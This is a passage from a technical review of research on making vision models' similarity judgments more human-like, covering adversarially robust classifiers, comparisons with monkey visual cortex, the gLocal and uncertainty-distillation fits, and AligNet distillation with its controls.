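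Each classifier predicted individual people's choices with 48.6% to 51.3% accuracy on images designed to make it disagree with another model. The majority choice of the nine other people who saw the same image predicted each person's choice with 85.0% to 86.8% accuracy. The classifiers did no better on images where all ten people agreed.

Every choice matches exactly one of the two models, so the average over the four classifiers had to be about 50%, but an individual classifier could still have scored much higher. When the researchers simulated participants whose choices followed one of the classifiers, with a realistic amount of disagreement, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%. In the real data, none of the four scored much higher than the others, so none had boundaries close to those of people.

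A score near 50% could exaggerate the mismatch, because the search exploits each classifier's weaknesses and might find a few peculiar errors in a model that usually agrees with people. To control for this, Reznik and colleagues also scored each classifier on the images designed to make two of the other three disagree. Agreement with people rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%, so a good part of the original mismatch was specific to the targeted models.

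The researchers also tested 17 other robust models that had not been used to make the images. On average, these models agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Chance agreement was 50%, so the models were only a little more than halfway from chance to human agreement. Models that resisted attacks better did not agree with people more, although 17 models are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

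Reznik and colleagues attribute the gap to adversarial training covering only a small part of the image space. The objective requires stable answers within 4/255 of each training photograph. A picture halfway between a lion and a golden retriever is much further than that from any training photograph, so the objective doesn't determine where one category should end and the other begin. This explanation fits the Gaziv experiment, in which many people still saw the original animal after alterations large enough to change the model's answer.

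The study does not show that adversarial training fails to help, because it included no ordinary classifiers, which might have done worse on the same images. All its models also used the same kind of perturbation limit, and it tested category choices rather than similarity judgments. Adversarial training keeps the usual category labels, so it adds no training signal for relating categories to one another as people do.

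### Comparisons with monkey visual cortex

Researchers can compare models directly with neurons in monkeys. They usually fit a weighted sum of a model's features to a neuron's responses, then use that sum to predict the neuron's responses to new images. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50 on neurons in inferior temporal cortex (IT), a high-level area involved in recognising objects. The two models predicted responses to natural photographs about equally well.

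The researchers then used each model to alter ten photographs so that the model predicted 11 different levels of response from a neuron. They showed the altered images to the same monkey the next day. For images from the robust model, the intended and recorded responses had an average correlation of 0.855, against 0.470 for the ordinary model. In a second monkey the figures were 0.711 and 0.308. Each average covers only five recording sites, chosen for their reliability, but the difference is large in both animals.

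The group later extended the experiment to five monkeys, ten networks and two more visual areas. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reports that adversarially trained versions of both ResNet and a vision transformer controlled neurons consistently. Images altered using these networks emphasised shape, while those from other networks emphasised texture. The group's 2026 account, the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex*, describes images designed to push neurons' firing far beyond its natural range.

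*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains how models that predict neural responses equally well can differ so much in how well they control them. Suppose a neuron responds only to an outline, but the fitted model gives equal weight to the outline and to a fine texture that varies a tenth as much across natural photographs. The mistaken texture term adds only about 1% to the variance of the predictions, so they remain almost perfect. But an image designed to raise the predicted response will change the texture as much as the outline, so half of the predicted increase will not occur. Adversarial training probably helps by removing many of the fine features that the fit could overweight.

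On unaltered images, robust models don't consistently match the brain better than ordinary models do. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum, spatial frequency preference and predictivity* reports that robust models better predict the responses of neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. But Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, found no improvement in similarity to V4 (a mid-level area) or IT.

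The measure compares how two observers, each a brain or a model, tell apart two categories such as cars and planes. Each observer's representation has a direction that best separates the categories. An image's position along that direction, called its decision variable, shows how car-like or plane-like the image is for that observer. The two observers' decision variables are correlated separately within each category, so separating cars from planes does not by itself raise the correlation. A high correlation means, for example, that the same cars are the most plane-like for both observers.

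Across 3,200 images in eight categories, the correlation between two monkeys was about 0.57. It averaged 0.29 between monkeys and 43 ordinary ImageNet models, and 0.27 between monkeys and nine adversarially trained models. These robust models correlated with one another at 0.69, so adversarial training had made them more similar to each other but not to the monkeys. Larger training sets didn't help either, as the 13 models that used them averaged 0.24 with the monkeys.

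These values are uncertain because they come from two monkeys, with 100 neurons from each, but they do not contradict the control experiments. Prince and colleagues also found little difference between ordinary and robust models on natural photographs. The robust models' advantage appeared when the models had to determine which changes to an image would affect a neuron, which decision variable correlation does not test.

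### Clean accuracy and transfer to new tasks

More robust models are usually less accurate on unaltered images. Reznik and colleagues report the following results for their four classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The attack combines several methods and changes each colour value by at most 4/255.

| Robust model | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
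| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B | 86.6 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The ordinary ResNet-101 in the 2022 study by Muttenthaler and colleagues reached 78.6%, about 8 points more than the robust version. The comparison is rough because the training and the test samples differed. The larger networks did better on both measures, which fits Mądry and colleagues' finding that resisting strong attacks takes considerably more capacity than classifying ordinary images. But their training also varied, and ResNet-101 had a shorter schedule than the other three.

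A model with lower accuracy on ImageNet can still be a good starting point for other tasks. Harrington and colleagues cite research by Davchev and colleagues (2019) in which adversarially robust models did better than ordinary ones at transfer learning, where a model trained on one task is adapted to another. This may be because features too large for an attack to erase are also less specific to the original categories, which would fit the successful inversions of images from unfamiliar categories. However, better transfer is not the same as shift robustness, because in transfer learning the model trains on examples of the new task.

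## What can be gained by re-weighting a frozen model to match odd-one-out choices?

The simplest way to train on human judgments leaves the network unchanged. Researchers run the 1,854 THINGS images through the network once, store the vectors, and learn a single transformation that brings the similarities between those vectors closer to people's odd-one-out choices. The transformation can only use information the network already represents.

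### Fitting a matrix to human choices

The transformation replaces each vector x with

x′ = Wx + b

where W is a square matrix and b is an offset. Each new number is a weighted sum of all the old ones, so W can stretch some directions of the space, shrink others and mix them. For a model with 768 numbers per image, W has 589,824 entries.

Suppose a toy model describes each image with two numbers, the first for whether it shows an animal and the second for how green it is. A lizard is (1, 2), a fern (0, 2) and a fish (1, 0). The dot product is 4 for lizard and fern, 1 for lizard and fish, and 0 for fern and fish, so the fish is the odd one out. If W doubles the first number and halves the second, the similarity of lizard and fern drops to 1 and that of lizard and fish rises to 4. The fern is now the odd one out, which is the choice most people would make.

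To find W and b, researchers compute the softmax probabilities for each triplet and minimise

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(aₛ, bₛ)

The sum runs over n triplets, and (aₛ, bₛ) is the pair that the person judged most alike in triplet s. A triplet adds 0.71 to the sum if the model gives that pair a probability of 0.49, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.9. Guessing evenly among the three pairs adds 1.10 per triplet.

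W has so many adjustable entries that it could overfit to particular objects. To test for this, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2022) fitted it on triplets from two-thirds of the objects and tested it on triplets from the remaining third. Discarding every triplet that mixed the two groups left about 433,000 choices for training and 54,000 for testing, out of the 1.46 million then available. On the unseen objects, the odd-one-out accuracy of one ViT-B trained on ImageNet rose from 38.3% to 50.5%. Without refitting, the same matrices also improved the match with two datasets in which people had arranged pictures on a screen.

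### Why an unconstrained fit harms other tasks

These fits usually include a penalty on the squared entries of W to limit memorisation. The penalty shrinks directions of the space that don't help to predict the choices. Broad properties such as being an animal or food predict most of the THINGS choices, because few triplets contain similar objects. The fit therefore shrinks the differences between similar objects.

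In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) measured the damage from re-weighting CLIP's ViT-L, using cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity). In the original model, a cat was slightly closer to a traffic light (0.285) than an otter was to a warthog (0.305). Re-weighting increased the distance between the cat and the traffic light to 1.379, a clear improvement, but it also reduced the distance between the otter and the warthog to 0.006, making them almost indistinguishable.

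After the transformation, only 12.2% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images kept the same nearest neighbour. Pose, colour and the number of objects no longer seemed to affect which images were close together. Average accuracy on new categories learned from five examples each fell from 67.7% to 47.6%.

### The gLocal objective

The same team's solution, called gLocal, aims to change the global structure (relations between distant categories) while keeping the local structure (relations between close neighbours). It minimises

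(1 − α) L_global + α L_local + λ ‖W − cI‖²

L_global is the loss on human choices given above. Without it, the transformation would add no information about people.

L_local preserves neighbours. For each ImageNet image i, a softmax turns its similarities to the m − 1 other images into shares that add up to 1. The original model gives shares qᵢⱼ and the transformed one gives rᵢⱼ:

L_local = −(1/(m² − m)) Σ qᵢⱼ log rᵢⱼ

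The sum runs over all pairs of different images. A close neighbour has a large share q, so the loss rises steeply if the transformation moves it away. A distant image has a small share, so moving it adds little to the loss. This term prevents the fit from disrupting neighbourhoods that the human choices don't cover.

The last term pulls W towards a scaled identity matrix cI, which multiplies every number in the vector by the same constant c and so leaves cosine similarities unchanged. The best c is the average of the diagonal entries of W. This term stops the fit from erasing directions just because THINGS provides no evidence about them. Strengthening the penalty moves the images back towards their original arrangement instead of collapsing them. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, adopted the same penalty because the plain penalty, when strong,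 can push accuracy below that of the untouched model.

With gLocal, 76.3% of images kept their nearest neighbour. A version without L_local kept 73.7%, so most of this preservation comes from the pull towards the scaled identity. For the CLIP models, the two versions' average results on later tasks also differed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

The conflict between global and local structure was milder than the unconstrained fit suggested. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared the ten directions along which the representations vary most with the remaining 758. The gLocal version resembled the unconstrained fit in the top ten and the original model in the rest. Its odd-one-out accuracy was only about 0.1 points lower than that of the unconstrained fit.

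### Few-shot learning and anomaly detection

The 2023 experiments tested whether the new arrangement helps with tasks unrelated to predicting human choices. For few-shot classification, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the frozen vectors with five labelled examples per class, using six datasets. In anomaly detection, the model has images of one "normal" class and must flag everything else. Each test image is scored by its average cosine distance from the five nearest normal images. The results give the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal image, so guessing yields 50%.

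The researchers chose the settings for gLocal by how well it predicted human choices, without tuning it on these tasks.

| CLIP model | Transformation | Odd-one-out | Few-shot | Anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, OpenAI data | none | 52.8% | 53.1% | 89.7% |
| | unconstrained | 59.9% | 41.2% | 90.8% |
| | gLocal | 59.9% | 55.0% | 91.5% |
| ViT-L, OpenAI data | none | 46.7% | 67.7% | 90.2% |
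| | unconstrained | 60.1% | 47.6% | 92.8% |
| | gLocal | 60.1% | 69.9% | 95.2% |
| ViT-L, LAION-2B data | none | 47.5% | 71.1% | 94.8% |
| | unconstrained | 60.5% | 50.7% | 93.1% |
| | gLocal | 60.4% | 72.3% | 96.7% |

The unconstrained fit hurt few-shot learning badly in all three models, but it improved anomaly detection in two of them. Telling one class from everything else depends more on broad distinctions, which this fit sharpens.

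The gains from gLocal were also largest where broad categories mattered. In the few-shot test Entity-13, a classifier sorts ImageNet photographs into 13 broad groups, and the test images come from subcategories absent from the training examples. The ViT-L trained on OpenAI data improved from 65.3% to 71.9% on this test. On the 100 narrow classes of CIFAR-100, it improved only from 72.2% to 73.0%, and the version trained on LAION-2B, a public set of about two billion captioned images, got slightly worse. A larger gain, from 73.7% to 87.1%, came in an anomaly test where the normal training images showed three subclasses of a group and the test images showed two others. The Entity-13 and anomaly tests both measure one kind of shift robustness, to unfamiliar members of a familiar category.

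Adding gLocal to Tip-Adapter, a few-shot learning method for image-text models, also raised the same ViT-L's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 45.8% to 64.5%. That is still below the 72.2% that the ordinary linear classifier reached without any human data. With a CLIP model trained on a smaller LAION dataset, gLocal made Tip-Adapter worse on all six datasets.

If W is invertible, as a matrix close to a scaled identity normally is, every linear classifier on the transformed vectors has an exact counterpart on the original ones. With unlimited labelled examples, the transformation therefore could not improve the best achievable linear classifier. It offers a better starting assumption about which differences matter, which helps when examples are few or when a method uses distances directly, as anomaly detection does. Muttenthaler and colleagues found the largest benefits with few examples. The original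 vectors remain available, so a developer can keep the old classifier, and its clean accuracy, for ordinary use.

To test whether the gains came from people's choices, the researchers replaced each choice with one of the two objects the person had not picked and repeated the gLocal fit. The resulting CLIP models did slightly worse than the original models and much worse than those fitted to the real choices, so the procedure alone does not produce the gains. But the control doesn't show that the gains require human judgments rather than any sensible information about broad categories. Fitting to triplets built from a dictionary's category hierarchy would have tested that.

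### Why models trained on ImageNet did not benefit

The team also applied gLocal to four networks trained on ImageNet labels: AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. All four improved on Entity-13, with ResNet-50 rising from 49.3% to 59.2%. On a related test with 30 groups, two improved and two got worse. On the other four few-shot datasets, every network got worse.

Anomaly detection scores for these networks fell in 35 of 36 comparisons in the main set-up, which treats one class at a time as normal. ResNet-50 dropped from 94.7% to 89.7% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The paper describes the anomaly detection results as showing no improvement, which understates the decline.

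Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that gLocal works only if the representation already contains the concepts people use to organise objects, and that ImageNet training may not supply them. The 2022 results support this. In that study, they sorted triplets by the property that made two of the objects alike. After fitting, image-text models did much better than ImageNet models on sports-related objects, for example. Properties such as "royal" were hard to recover from most networks, while those related to food and animals were easier.

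Image-text models, by contrast, have the concepts but do not arrange images by them. Captions may carry too little information about how distant categories relate, or the training objective may not use the information they carry. CLIP's objective requires an image to be close to its own caption and far from others, and once two groups of images are far apart, their exact positions hardly affect the loss. Their arrangement may then depend largely on the model's random initial weights. The 2023 experiments cannot distinguish between these two explanations. If the second is right, a different objective or starting point could provide some of the same benefit without human data.

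### Learning from probabilities instead of single choices

Most THINGS triplets have only one recorded answer, even when people would disagree. Suppose 45% of people would pair the knife with the candelabra, 30% the table with the candelabra, and 25% the knife with the table. If the one person who saw this triplet chose the first pair, the loss keeps falling as the model's probability for that pair approaches 100%, even though only 45% of people would choose it.

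In 2024 Muttenthaler and colleagues introduced uncertainty distillation, which replaces the single answer with estimated probabilities for all three pairs. The estimates come from VICE, a statistical model that describes each THINGS object by a set of dimensions and learns an average and a spread for each one. The researchers drew 50 samples from these distributions, computed the choice probabilities for each sample, and averaged them. In this way, VICE uses answers to many other triplets to estimate how people would divide on this one. The new loss is

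L_soft = (1/n) Σ Σ p* log(p*/q)

where the inner sum covers the three pairs, p* is the estimated human probability and q is the model's. In the example, it reaches its minimum of zero when the model gives 45%, 30% and 25%. The full objective keeps the pull towards a scaled identity but drops L_local, so it needs no ImageNet images.

This method raised the odd-one-out accuracy of SigLIP-So400m, the larger of the two SigLIP models, from 44.24% to 61.7%, against a noise ceiling of 66.7%. (The researchers later used the transformed model as a teacher for other networks.) Most of this increase probably comes from the linear transformation itself, because CLIP models reached about 60% with single choices. The probabilities seem to help more with predicting uncertainty. On Levels, the new method matched or beat gLocal at predicting people's choices, how much they disagreed and how long they took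 to answer.

The next table shows the effect of uncertainty distillation on eight models. The fine-grained triplets come from Levels.

| Model | THINGS, before | THINGS, after | Fine-grained, before | Fine-grained, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, ImageNet labels | 39.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% | 43.4% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet labels | 34.9% | 45.5% | 46.0% | 42.7% |
| ViT-L, ImageNet labels | 34.8% | 44.4% | 40.8% | 39.3% |
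| DINOv1 ViT-B, ImageNet without labels | 46.8% | 56.8% | 62.9% | 60.9% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B, larger image set without labels | 51.2% | 60.5% | 57.7% | 55.7% |
| CapPa ViT-B, trained to write captions | 40.6% | 61.0% | 49.4% | 53.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B, images and text | 43.2% | 61.5% | 53.4% | 57.7% |
| SigLIP So400m, images and text | 44.2% | 61.7% | 57.3% | 58.9% |

All eight models improved on THINGS, but only the three trained with text also improved on fine-grained triplets. The other five got worse, despite the penalty meant to protect local structure. Preserving which images a model places close together does not make those groupings more human-like, since the model's original fine distinctions may differ from people's.

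### What a linear map cannot do

If a network gives two images identical vectors, the vectors remain identical after any transformation. A linear map also can't extract information that the network encodes only in non-linear combinations of its numbers. The three ImageNet classifiers in the table stayed at 44% to 50% after fitting, apparently because of one of these limits. DINOv1, which has the same architecture as the ViT-B and learned from the same photographs without labels, reached 56.8%, so the photographs alone don't explain the low scores. Training on labels may have removed distinctions that didn't help tell the 1,000 classes apart, or stored them in a form that W cannot use. A non-linear transformation could help distinguish these cases, but the 2022 study did not include one.

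Scores after fitting are less reliable for ranking models that score close together. Avitan and Golan fitted 20 vision models to the THINGS choices and used each fitted model to generate artificial answers with as much randomness as people show. They then refitted all 20 models from scratch to each set of answers and checked whether the model that had generated the answers predicted them best. Even with 4.2 million training triplets, it did so less than 80% of the time, against 5% by chance. The errors consistently favoured some models over others, and arose mainly because fitting changes each model's similarity structure. A half-point difference between two fitted image-text models is therefore weak evidence about which was more human-like before fitting. The gap between SigLIP and the ImageNet classifiers is more than 11 points, which is much harder to attribute to these errors.

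A fixed W also gives each pair of images the same similarity in every situation, whereas people change what they attend to. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, let an additional context image determine the weighting:

s(i, j | c) = x′ᵢᵀ A_c x′ⱼ

Here A_c is a matrix that a small added layer computes from the context image c. In one example, the three images show a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model with a fixed transformation groups the two vehicles and picks the dog as the odd one out. When the context image shows a deer, both people and the context-sensitive model pick the canoe. Across six pretrained models, adding context raised odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15% over a fixed transformation.

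The design of the data probably makes context look more important than it is in the ordinary odd-one-out task. Participants saw the context image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues then built triplets from those two images and one the participant had not picked, which they counted as the odd one out. The right answer was therefore the image least like the context image, and a model without access to the context image lacked the information people had used to choose.

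## Can human similarity structure be passed on to a whole network by distillation?

A linear transformation cannot restore distinctions that a frozen network has lost, so even the best-fitting transformation left ImageNet classifiers far from human choices. Retraining all of a network's weights could remove this limit, but the millions of human choices in THINGS cover only 1,854 pictures. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) reports that powerful vision models fine-tuned directly on these pictures quickly overfit and forget many of their earlier skills.

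The 2024 study by Muttenthaler and colleagues, published in *Nature* in November 2025, addresses the shortage of human judgments with AligNet, a method based on distillation, in which a student model is trained to match the outputs of a teacher model. The teacher is first trained to imitate human choices on THINGS. It then makes odd-one-out choices about more than a million other photographs in place of people.

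### How AligNet works

The teacher is SigLIP-So400m with frozen weights and a linear transformation learned by uncertainty distillation, which fits the estimated probabilities of human choices. The researchers ran all 1,281,167 ImageNet training photographs through this model and grouped the resulting vectors into 500 clusters with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each image to the nearest cluster centre and moves each centre to the average of its images. They chose 500 using the elbow criterion, which picks the point where adding clusters stops making them much tighter. The clustering does not use ImageNet's category labels.

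To build each triplet, they drew two images at random from one cluster and one from another. They made ten million triplets this way, having found that more did not improve results on later tasks. For each triplet, a softmax turns the teacher's three similarities into probabilities, called soft labels because they record how close the similarities were as well as which pair was most similar.

The student then trains on the same triplets by minimising

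(1/B) Σ Σ p log(p/q) + λ ‖θ − θ*‖²

The outer sum runs over the B triplets in a batch and the inner sum over the three pairs in each triplet. The first term, an average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, has the same form as the loss in uncertainty distillation. Here p is the teacher's probability for a pair, in place of the estimated human one, and q is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives the three pairs 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. This triplet contributes

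0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 ≈ 0.085

The loss is in nats because it uses natural logarithms. In this example, the student's odd one out already matches the teacher's, so its accuracy is perfect, but the loss is still above zero. Training makes the first pair more similar and the other two less similar until the student's outputs match the teacher's 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

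The student's similarities are divided by a temperature of 100 before the softmax, and the teacher's by 1. To produce the same probabilities, the gaps between the student's similarities must therefore be 100 times as large as the teacher's. The student copies the pattern of similarities rather than their absolute size, and can do so with a vector of a different length.

The last term of the objective keeps the student's weights, θ, close to their values before fine-tuning, θ*. A ViT-B has about 87 million of these weights. A larger λ penalizes changes to them more heavily. Without this term, the student could match the teacher's probabilities by overwriting useful features from pretraining.

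Muttenthaler and colleagues applied the method to seven main student models, which they had also fitted with uncertainty distillation alone. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025), this fine-tuning takes several orders of magnitude less computation than retraining from scratch.

### Agreement with people after fine-tuning

Levels is the best test of the students because its human judgments were not used to fit the teacher or train the students. However, its photographs come from ImageNet, as do the training triplets. The table shows how often each model matched the majority choice.

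| Student | Coarse, before | Coarse, after | Fine, before | Fine, after | Boundary, before | Boundary, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, ImageNet labels | 40.1% | 67.1% | 51.3% | 58.9% | 92.2% | 93.8% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet labels | 36.1% | 67.7% | 46.0% | 60.0% | 88.7% | 94.0% |
| ViT-L, ImageNet labels | 35.5% | 68.6% | 40.8% | 59.5% | 93.7% | 94.2% |
| CapPa ViT-B | 43.0% | 66.1% | 49.4% | 60.2% | 70.4% | 93.1% |
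| DINOv1 ViT-B | 52.4% | 65.7% | 62.9% | 62.9% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 57.4% | 68.6% | 57.7% | 62.2% | 89.7% | 93.5% |
| SigLIP ViT-B | 46.9% | 68.5% | 53.4% | 60.9% | 82.0% | 93.8% |
| Agreement between people | 61.9% | | 65.9% | | 89.2% | |

Scores improved most on coarse-grained triplets, where ViT-L went from worst to best. The Max Planck Society's headline figure of a 93.5% improvement is ViT-L's relative gain. In absolute terms, the model gained 33 percentage points from a starting score barely above chance.

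Retraining the whole network helped most for the models that a linear transformation had helped least. With its weights frozen, ViT-L reached 41.8% on coarse-grained triplets after uncertainty distillation, 27 points below its AligNet score. SigLIP ViT-B reached 68.2% with the linear transformation alone, and full retraining added only 0.3 points. CapPa did slightly better with the transformation than with AligNet. This fits the earlier evidence that models trained with text already have the broad concepts, whereas the ImageNet classifiers had to learn them from the teacher. But on fine-grained triplets, retraining beat the linear transformation for all seven students, including those trained with text.

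All seven students scored above the human reliability figure on coarse-grained and class-boundary triplets. A model can do this without being more humanlike than people, because a majority answer is easier to match than individual ones. If four of five people choose the candelabra as the odd one out, agreement between people is 80%, but a model that also chooses it scores 100%. On THINGS, where the model must match one person's answer to each triplet, the students scored between 59.4% and 62.5%, below the noise ceiling of 66.7%.

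DINOv1 was the only student that did not improve on fine-grained triplets. It scored 62.92% both before and after distillation, higher than any other model, while the teacher scored 58.9%. DINOv1 had little to gain from copying a teacher that was worse at fine distinctions. Regularization towards its starting weights may explain why it did not get worse either.

The students also improved on older datasets. For the 118 photographs that people had arranged on a screen, ViT-B's rank correlation with human similarities rose from 0.056 to 0.748. Another dataset contains similarity ratings within single categories, which test finer distinctions. Agreement increased for animals and cars, but the methods did not clearly differ for fruits, furniture and vegetables. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that this is because THINGS contains more concepts related to animals and cars.

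### Model uncertainty and response times

If a student has learned how close the choice is in each triplet, it should be least certain about the triplets that people find hard. The researchers measured a model's uncertainty by the entropy of its three probabilities, −Σ q ln q. The entropy is 0.80 for probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, 1.03 for 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and 1.10, the maximum, for three equal probabilities. They compared the models' entropy with how long people took to answer. The median response time was 2.0 seconds for class-boundary triplets, 3.1 for fine-grained ones and 3.3 for coarse-grained ones.

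Before fine-tuning, the models' uncertainty had almost no relation to human response time on coarse-grained and fine-grained triplets, with rank correlations from −0.01 to 0.18. AligNet raised the correlation for every student on every type of triplet. On coarse-grained triplets, it reached 0.48 to 0.51 according to the article, but close to 0.4 according to its supplement. Both figures exceed 0.33, the correlation between response time and disagreement among the five people who judged each of these triplets. Disagreement is also a sign of difficulty, but five answers give a noisy estimate of it, so a model's probabilities can track difficulty at least as well.

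The same students trained with a teacher that had not been fitted to human choices always had lower correlations, and for DINOv2 this training reduced the correlation on all three types of triplet. The human data therefore contributed to the match with response times.

### Few-shot learning and robustness to new images

Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted linear probes to the students to test whether the new representations were useful for other tasks. In one-shot classification, the probe gets a single labelled example of each class. The main comparison covered four models and ten datasets, including birds, flowers, textures and scenes. Accuracy rose in 32 of the 40 cases. Among the largest gains, DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate on a dataset of cat and dog breeds.

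Larger classifiers benefited more. With ten examples per class, average accuracy increased by 2.4 points for ViT-S, 6.3 for ViT-B and 8.3 for ViT-L. The researchers suggest that a bigger network can more easily add the broad structure to what it already represents. The bigger ImageNet classifiers also had more room to improve, because their original representations matched human judgments less well.

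Every student also improved on all four BREEDS benchmarks, which include Entity-13 and test recognition of unfamiliar subcategories, such as poodles after training on Dalmatians. Before AligNet, ViT-S was the best of the three ImageNet classifiers and ViT-L the worst, but afterwards the ranking reversed. In the students' representations, images from the same everyday category moved closer together, and images from different broad categories, such as animals and vehicles, moved apart. This would explain the gains, because it would place poodles closer to Dalmatians and further from unrelated objects.

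All the main students also improved on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, by up to 9.5 points, which is a gain in robustness to distribution shift rather than to adversarial attacks. Absolute accuracy remained low. After AligNet, ViT-B classified 15.2% of these images correctly and SigLIP ViT-B classified 37%.

The gains were smaller on the damaged images of ImageNet-C and the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R, where accuracy rose by an average of 1.8 and 1.4 points respectively. The SigLIP models got slightly worse on both, so the Max Planck Society's statement that the aligned models lost no performance is a little too strong. The researchers argue that AligNet gives models clearer concepts, which don't help when image damage or an unusual artistic style causes the mistake.

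Average accuracy rose by 1.5 points on ImageNet-ReaL, which uses the standard photographs with corrected labels. Models pretrained on ImageNet gained the least on these ImageNet-based tests. Students pretrained on other data may have benefited partly from seeing ImageNet photographs during fine-tuning. Separating this effect from that of the human judgments would require a comparison that fine-tunes students on the same photographs without the judgments.

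### How much the human judgments contribute

The researchers ran such a comparison by leaving out the linear transformation that had fitted the teacher to THINGS. They repeated the clustering, soft labels, fine-tuning and the rest of the procedure with the original SigLIP-So400m, and called the resulting dataset UnAligNet. Students trained on it learned from a large image-text model but received no information from the odd-one-out choices.

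On one-shot classification, these students did almost as well as those trained on AligNet. The aligned teacher gave better results in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset, compared with about 55 expected by chance, and the researchers found the effect statistically significant at the 1% level. But the typical difference was much smaller than the improvement over the original models, so most of the few-shot gain came from copying a strong teacher, and human judgments added a modest, fairly consistent amount.

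The judgments mattered more for agreement with people. The next table shows the average scores of the seven main students and how much of the total gain the unaligned teacher achieved.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | Unaligned teacher | Aligned teacher | Share of gain from unaligned teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS | 41.5% | 48.2% | 61.1% | 34% |
| Levels, coarse-grained | 44.5% | 54.7% | 67.5% | 45% |
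| Levels, fine-grained | 51.6% | 57.6% | 60.7% | 65% |
| Levels, class-boundary | 86.7% | 91.4% | 93.8% | 67% |

On THINGS, about two-thirds of the average improvement depended on the human data, but the share varied widely between students. The three ImageNet classifiers gained 12.6 points from the unaligned teacher and another 11.3 from aligning the teacher with the human data. The other four students, which already had good pretraining, gained only 2.3 points from the unaligned teacher and another 14.1 from the alignment, so about 86% of their improvement came from the human data.

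Fine-grained triplets show the opposite pattern. Muttenthaler and colleagues were surprised that these improved at all, since THINGS mostly concerns broad differences, and they suggest that the human information combined with the teacher's knowledge of fine detail. The control mainly supports the role of the teacher's knowledge, because ViT-S rose from 51.3% to 58.8% with the unaligned teacher and to only 58.9% with the aligned one. The unaligned teacher also provided about 70% of the average gain on similarity ratings within single categories.

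Distillation helps when the teacher's similarities are better than the student's, but copying an unaligned teacher can make the student worse. DINOv2 originally scored 57.4% on coarse-grained triplets, above the unaligned teacher's 50.2%, and fine-tuning with that teacher lowered its score to 49.4%. Fine-tuning with the teacher aligned on human data raised the score to 68.6%.

In a separate experiment, the team picked 200 pairs of images, with both images in each pair from the same category, on which the two versions of ViT-B disagreed most. Half the pairs were more similar according to the AligNet version and half according to the other. Some pairs were photographs of red pandas or golf carts that differed in style or colour. Forty-nine people rated how similar the images in each pair were in content. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the AligNet version's similarities and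 −0.12 with the other version's, and every participant gave higher average ratings to the pairs that the AligNet version placed closer together.

The result shows that human data can change how a network treats images within a category, even though the teacher was given only one image of each THINGS object. But the difference is larger than it would be on ordinary images, because the pairs were chosen for extreme disagreement. Participants were also told to ignore superficial visual features, which probably favoured the model that gives such features less weight.

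### Whether the structure has to come from people's choices

The unaligned teacher agreed with people on only 44.2% of THINGS triplets, but its seven students averaged 48.2%, so they must have got some of their human-like structure from elsewhere. One likely source is the choice of triplets. A triplet with two images from one cluster and one from another tests broad groupings, and a student trained on many of these learns to keep the groups apart. The rest may come from the students' own pretraining.

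Other ways of teaching broad groups also raise agreement with human judgments. Mehta and Bonner assigned ImageNet's categories to eight classes by three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. A network trained from scratch on these eight classes matched human similarity judgments on THINGS better than the same network trained on the original 1,000 categories. It did slightly worse than a network trained on eight classes derived from CLIP. A network trained with CLIP-derived coarse labels on only 10,000 photographs, about 1% of the data, still matched human judgments better than the 1,000-category network trained on the full set.

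These networks needed no similarity judgments, although the eight handmade classes do reflect what scientists already know about human vision. Some of what AligNet takes from THINGS may therefore be available without such judgments. But the results don't show that coarse labels could replace the judgments, because Mehta and Bonner did not include AligNet students in their comparison, and eight classes can't convey how people's answers split on a difficult triplet, which the aligned teacher's probabilities do convey.

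The comparison with an unaligned teacher measures how much adding THINGS to this teacher helps. Like the control for gLocal, it doesn't test whether a hierarchy of categories would have helped as much.

### What the other parts of the procedure contribute

Replacing the cluster-based triplets with random ones consistently and substantially lowered one-shot accuracy. If the 500 clusters were equal in size, only about 0.6% of random triplets would contain two images from the same cluster, so the student would rarely train on two similar images and a clearly different third. Drawing two images from one ImageNet category and one from another worked as well as using clusters. The method thus needs triplets that mix similar and dissimilar images, but it doesn't matter much whether the groups come from labels or from the teacher.

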